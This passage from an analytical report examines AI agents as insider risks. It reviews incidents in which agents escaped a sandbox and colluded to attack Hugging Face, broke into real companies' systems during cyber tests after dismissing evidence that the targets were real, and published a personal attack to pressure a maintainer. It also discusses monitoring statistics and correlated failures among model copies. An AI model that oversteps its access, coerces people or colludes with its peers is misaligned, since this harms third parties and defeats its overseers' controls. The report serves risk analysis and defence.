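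The MJ Rathbun case is the closest real-world parallel to the blackmail experiment. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. It used only its ability to publish and didn't hide what it was doing. The harm was small compared with a deleted database, but the attack is hard to explain as an error.

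### The gravest cases were break-ins

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no legitimate access to it, and Claude had no legitimate access to the organizations' systems it got into during Anthropic's tests. These incidents are among the most serious on the list, but they are weak evidence about what agents do with legitimate access.

The Medicare case falls in between. An OpenAI agent bypassed the controls on a statistics portal and reached non-public files, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026). Investigators found no patient records among them. Some of the other break-ins may not involve misaligned agents, because a criminal could have sent the agent. Spain's data protection authority has only the affected company's notification of one such breach, and the authority's deputy director warns against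 drawing conclusions yet in Help Net Security's *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (2026). A criminal could also have been behind the attacks described in The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026).

The intruders at Hugging Face were OpenAI's own agents, which OpenAI had given a task and a sealed test environment. They got out through a previously unknown software flaw. METR found in its August 2026 investigation that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. From OpenAI's side, they resembled an employee with a pass to one room who forces the door to the next. The case shows that an agent may treat a limit as one more obstacle in its task, even if it has no grudge or plan of its own.

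Anthropic's models didn't have to force anything. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had reached real systems, as it explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Three models then behaved differently as signs appeared that their targets were real:

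- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognized that the system was real, and it carried on. It got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.
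- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic at first called this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. In a September follow-up, however, it found that Claude had tended to dismiss or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and had been willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic called these problems "biased reasoning" and "recklessness".

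The September judgement fits the evidence better. A security tester who has been told that a building is a film set might reasonably break a window, but he should stop if he finds a family eating dinner there. Opus 4.7 had equivalent evidence in four runs and didn't stop. This was misalignment, because Anthropic never wanted the task done with those consequences, but it wasn't disloyalty, since the model was still working on the task its developer had assigned.

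Anthropic later widened its search to 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. It found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system in January 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Properly closing that partner's connections would have prevented them all, whatever the models' reasoning, which strongly supports the access view. But the Hugging Face attack is a reason not to rely on that view completely, because the connection there was closed and the agents found a way through.

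These tests also differ from office work because they told the agent to break into something and left the method open. An agent that processes travel claims has no such instruction, so its owner can't assume that it would attack another company whenever it got stuck.

### How often does it happen?

The closest thing to a rate of such misuse comes from Anthropic's automated monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to a limited group. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's unofficial notes on the company's results, the model bypassed a restriction in fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses and transferred data without authorization in fewer than 1 in 500,000. The monitoring found no openly malicious actions.

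Those rates are low, but agents respond very often. If a company's agents produced a million responses a day, the same limits would allow up to 100 evasions and two unauthorized transfers. The figures cover only what the monitor detected. Because they count responses, they don't show what share of agents would ever misuse their access.

Surveys of companies are much less reassuring. In research by SailPoint, an identity-security company, cited by ITPro, 39% of respondents said that agents had accessed systems they weren't authorized to use, and 33% said that agents had accessed inappropriate data. One incident in a year is enough for a company to answer yes, so the figures could be this high even if agents misuse access in a very small share of their responses. The figures also don't distinguish agents that evaded controls from agents whose owners had set their permissions carelessly.

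### The view the evidence favours

Incidents involving agents in use today support the access view. When someone had granted the agent its access, the cause was usually a mistake by the agent, and narrower permissions or a confirmation step it couldn't skip would have prevented the worst losses. Owners would have been right to fix those permissions even if they knew nothing about the agent's aims.

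An agent's aims matter more when its job consists of judgement, because permissions can't limit it to writing correct labels or warning the right people. Before giving an agent such a job, a company should test what the agent does when it disagrees with an instruction, and give it an approved way to express disagreement.

The argument for going as far as treating agents as possible malicious insiders still rests on simulations that researchers built to produce failures. One well-documented case from real-world use could change that if it showed an agent deliberately using its legitimate access to cause harm and then hiding what it had done.

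## Do safeguards against one insider hold against many copies of one model?

A two-person rule can protect an organization that can't tell which of its insiders are trustworthy. For example, a vault may open only when two managers each enter half of the combination. A related safeguard, separation of duties, divides a job into steps and gives them to different people, so the clerk who adds a supplier to the payment system can't also release the money. Both safeguards assume that whatever makes one person fail, such as greed or a phone scam, usually won't affect the other. That assumption is much weaker for two copies of one AI model, because they have the same training.

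### Insiders who acted together

People don't always fail independently either. In 2004 thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where two managers had to work together to open the vault. The thieves kidnapped the families of two managers and blackmailed both into helping, according to *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014). Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.

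Bunn and Sagan wrote their guide for nuclear security managers, many of whom plan for only one insider. Bunn and Sagan cite a survey in which no nuclear security expert rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. But such groups committed about 10% of the crimes in one database. In 1998, insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb.

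Conspiracies are still more common in *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a study of 2,402 cases by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). One person acted alone in 51% of cases, two people acted together in 18%, and three or more in 31%. The median loss was $55,000 for one person, $125,000 for two and $324,000 for three or more. But each examiner described the largest case they had recently investigated, which probably overrepresents conspiracies, and many of the accomplices were suppliers or customers. The figures can't show how often two approvers in the same office would conspire, but they do show that planning for only one insider leaves out many real frauds.

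AI agents may be easier to recruit into a plot than people, who may report it, as the Tesla employee did. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had meant to keep its agents fully isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate through a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) looked at 533 agents that were using the board before the attack began. Over 90% of them quickly joined the attack. They recognized that it was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

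Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes most of the activity to one internal OpenAI model and roughly 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack is therefore good evidence that copies of one model can conspire, but weaker evidence that agents from unrelated developers can. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* lists collusion between agents among the threats that are severely under-studied.

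### When the second approver is a copy of the first

Two copies of a model can also fail together without communicating. Suppose one AI agent prepares a company's payments and another has to approve them. A fraudulent invoice arrives. Let q be the chance that either agent, considered alone, fails to stop it. Let r be the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The chance that both fail is:

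q² + r·q(1−q)

The first part, q², is the chance if the agents are independent. The second part is the extra risk from their shared weaknesses.

Suppose q is 1%. If r is 0, both agents fail on 0.01% of fraudulent invoices, or one in 10,000. If r is 0.5, both fail on about 0.5%, about fifty times as many. If r is 1, both fail on 1%, so the second agent adds no protection. Even a correlation of 0.1 would make a joint failure about eleven times as likely as with independent approvers.

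### How far models' errors coincide

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of correlation by giving small models questions about common misconceptions, each with one right and one wrong answer. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for two copies of the same model and 0.40 for two different models. Ten copies of one model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty copies were hardly better.

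With these correlations and the same q of 1%, two copies of one model would both miss about 68 fraudulent invoices in 10,000, and two different models would both miss about 41. Using a different model for the second approver would be an improvement, but the two would still both miss the same fraudulent invoice about forty times as often as independent approvers would.

Telling each copy to play a different role, such as a sceptic or a subject expert, also helped, reducing the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy. Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to training on which answers people prefer. In one pair of otherwise similar models, that training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

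These correlations come from questions that were hard for the models, and rare errors may behave differently. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) represents models' errors with a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical method for linking separate risks. If the copula is accurate, rare errors coincide less than common ones, so 0.68 would be too high for a 1% failure rate. But it could badly underestimate the risk from a rare fault in a model's weights, because every copy of the model would have that fault.

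Errors also coincide across a much wider range of models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both answered wrongly. In a set of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

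In one pair, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. A company that buys its second approver from another supplier should therefore ask whether the two products are built on the same model.

These percentages don't show how often two models fail together, because they count only the questions where both failed. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead measures how often both models give the same wrong answer, as a share of all cases where at least one is wrong.

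A larger panel of models may not help if the majority decides. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. This matters because under a two-person rule, either person can block an action. If any one model could do the same, the panel might stop many errors that a majority would approve. It would also block many good actions, since one mistaken model would be enough.

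A company might try to avoid this by having the models ask a person only when they are unsure. That wouldn't catch the errors reported in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), where GPT-4.1 and Claude models were sometimes confidently wrong in the same way. All four models tested were wrong on six of 46 questions. The sample is too small to show much more than that agreement between models from different companies doesn't prove they are right.

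These studies all measure mistakes on questions with known answers, and deliberate misuse of access may coincide less across models. In the simulated job for a dishonest founder, for example, DeepSeek V4 always altered the records and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Sonnet might have stopped DeepSeek's changes if it had been able to veto them, but a second copy of DeepSeek probably wouldn't have.

### Five thousand customers and one model

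The same problem is larger when thousands of organizations use one model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5,000 organizations each have a 0.1% chance every year that an AI agent seriously misuses its access. The average is five cases a year, whether the agents fail independently or share a fault that affects all of them at once. Independent failures would produce a few cases in most years, while a shared fault would produce none in most years and 5,000 in about one year out of a thousand.

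| How the agents fail | Average cases a year | Chance of any case in a year | Size of a bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 5 | 99.3% | Rarely more than 15 cases |
| All together, through one shared fault | 5 | 0.1% | 5,000 cases |
| In two halves, on two unrelated models | 5 | 0.2% | Usually 2,500 cases |

Five companies can hire experts to restore their databases in the same year, but 5,000 companies would have to wait. An insurer that could easily pay five claims might go bankrupt if it had to pay 5,000. Dividing customers evenly between two unrelated models halves the number of companies a disaster usually affects, but makes a disaster about twice as likely.

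An individual company has little reason to consider any of this when choosing a model, because its own risk is 0.1% in every row. A good record might also mislead it. With one shared fault of this kind, there is a 98% chance of 20 years without a single case, so a long quiet period would be very weak evidence that the model is safe.

### Many copies can reveal a fault early

Most faults probably wouldn't affect every customer on the same day, because the agents do different work. Suppose a model has a fault, and each of its 5,000 copies has a 0.1% chance of showing it in a given month. The chance that at least one copy shows it that month is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. If a company had the only copy, the fault would take more than 80 years to appear, on average.

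Sharing a model therefore makes the worst case larger but also makes early discovery more likely, since anyone who discovers one agent's failure can warn everyone else who uses the model. But someone has to recognize the fault, and if people recognize only one case in ten, the chance of discovery in the first month falls to about 39%. In a trial with 50 customers, the chance that any of them would even see the fault in a month is only about 5%.

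Early discovery fails completely if the copies behave well until something triggers the fault in all of them at once. The trigger could be a date or an update to a program that most customers use, and nobody has to plant it. Claude Mythos 5, for example, took the year 2026 as evidence that it was in a simulation, and any copy that reasoned this way would have seen the same date.

In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack calls it a major warning shot and possibly the last one. That prediction can't be checked yet, but it is a good reason to prepare for a fault that doesn't first appear in one company's test.

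### Who would see the pattern?

If AI agents at five companies each unexpectedly delete a database, each company sees one accident. Only someone who knows about all five accidents, and knows that the agents use the same model, is likely to suspect a shared fault.

Organizations have often failed to combine such evidence about people. Before Major Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, the Army kept detailed files on its officers only at their local bases and destroyed the files when the officers moved. Two offices of an FBI-led task force each thought the other was monitoring his messages to a suspected terrorist. Sharif Mobley worked at five US nuclear plants before police in Yemen arrested him over alleged links to al-Qaeda. He had made threatening remarks to coworkers, but apparently none of them reported him.

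Bunn and Sagan found that the nuclear industry routinely shared lessons from safety incidents but had no comparable system for security incidents. Embarrassment may be part of the reason. In the ACFE study, 46% of victim organizations didn't refer their case to law enforcement, and 35% of those cited fear of bad publicity. A company whose AI agent has wiped its customers' records may be just as reluctant to tell anyone.

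The developer is the obvious candidate to combine the evidence, because it may be able to search many customers' activity at once. But it may not see what happens on customers' own computers, and it has a commercial interest in calling a fault minor.

Outside investigators would need the developer's cooperation. METR and its partner spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI to study one incident. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and they warn that those agents were often unreliable. OpenAI set the limits of the investigation and could remove confidential information from the report. METR admits that it considered whether a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, though it stands by its conclusions.

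It would be safer if customers also reported serious incidents to a body outside the developer. A useful report could be short, giving the model version, the agent's permissions, what the agent did and what it had read beforehand. The body should also accept reports from the public, since a shopper who receives someone else's order details may notice the fault before the shop does. In the ACFE study, tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, and almost a third of those tips came from customers and suppliers.

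### Who could cut off every copy?

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can cut off every customer's access to it, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. But if customers have downloaded the model, each of them has to shut down its own copy because the developer can't. Withdrawing a model doesn't cancel its agents' access tokens or scheduled jobs, so customers still have to do that themselves. Companies that connect many customers can sometimes do it for them, as Salesloft and Salesforce did with Drift's tokens.

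The victim of an attack can usually protect only itself. Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents on 13 July, but OpenAI has said the agents kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after that.

Stopping every copy could also do a lot of damage. Suppose 5,000 organizations would each lose $20,000 for every day without their agents, and a shared fault would cost each of them $1 million. A one-day stop would cost $100 million, and the fault could cost $5 billion. If stopping would prevent the whole loss, it is worthwhile when the chance that the fault is about to affect everyone is above 2%. If the developer could suspend only deletions and payments, at a tenth of the cost, that threshold would fall to 0.2%. These amounts are invented, and a hospital or water utility might suffer harm that they don't include, but the example shows why it is useful to be able to suspend dangerous actions without stopping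 everything else. Customers would also need people who can do the essential work by hand in the meantime.

Someone who can stop the AI agents at 5,000 organizations is also an insider, and a false alarm, a bribe or a forged order could lead that person to stop them all. A full stop should therefore require approval from two people, neither of whom should rely on an AI agent's summary of the evidence.

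### The case for the scale view

The scale view is the most convincing on this question. Measurements of correlated errors give good reason to doubt that a second copy is an independent check, and the Hugging Face attack shows that copies can cooperate even when their owner tries to keep them apart. The view's main weakness is that there is no known incident in which a fault in one model led its agents to misuse their access at many unconnected customers.

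Limits on access still provide some of the best protection. A limit on deletions that doesn't depend on a model's judgement works on every copy, whether the copies fail separately or together. The two-person rule is also worth keeping if the second approver is a person who checks the facts independently, for example by calling a supplier before approving a payment to a changed account number. Using a different model as the second approver is weaker protection. Until someone measures how often pairs of models approve the same harmful action, a company should count two copies of one model as a single approver.
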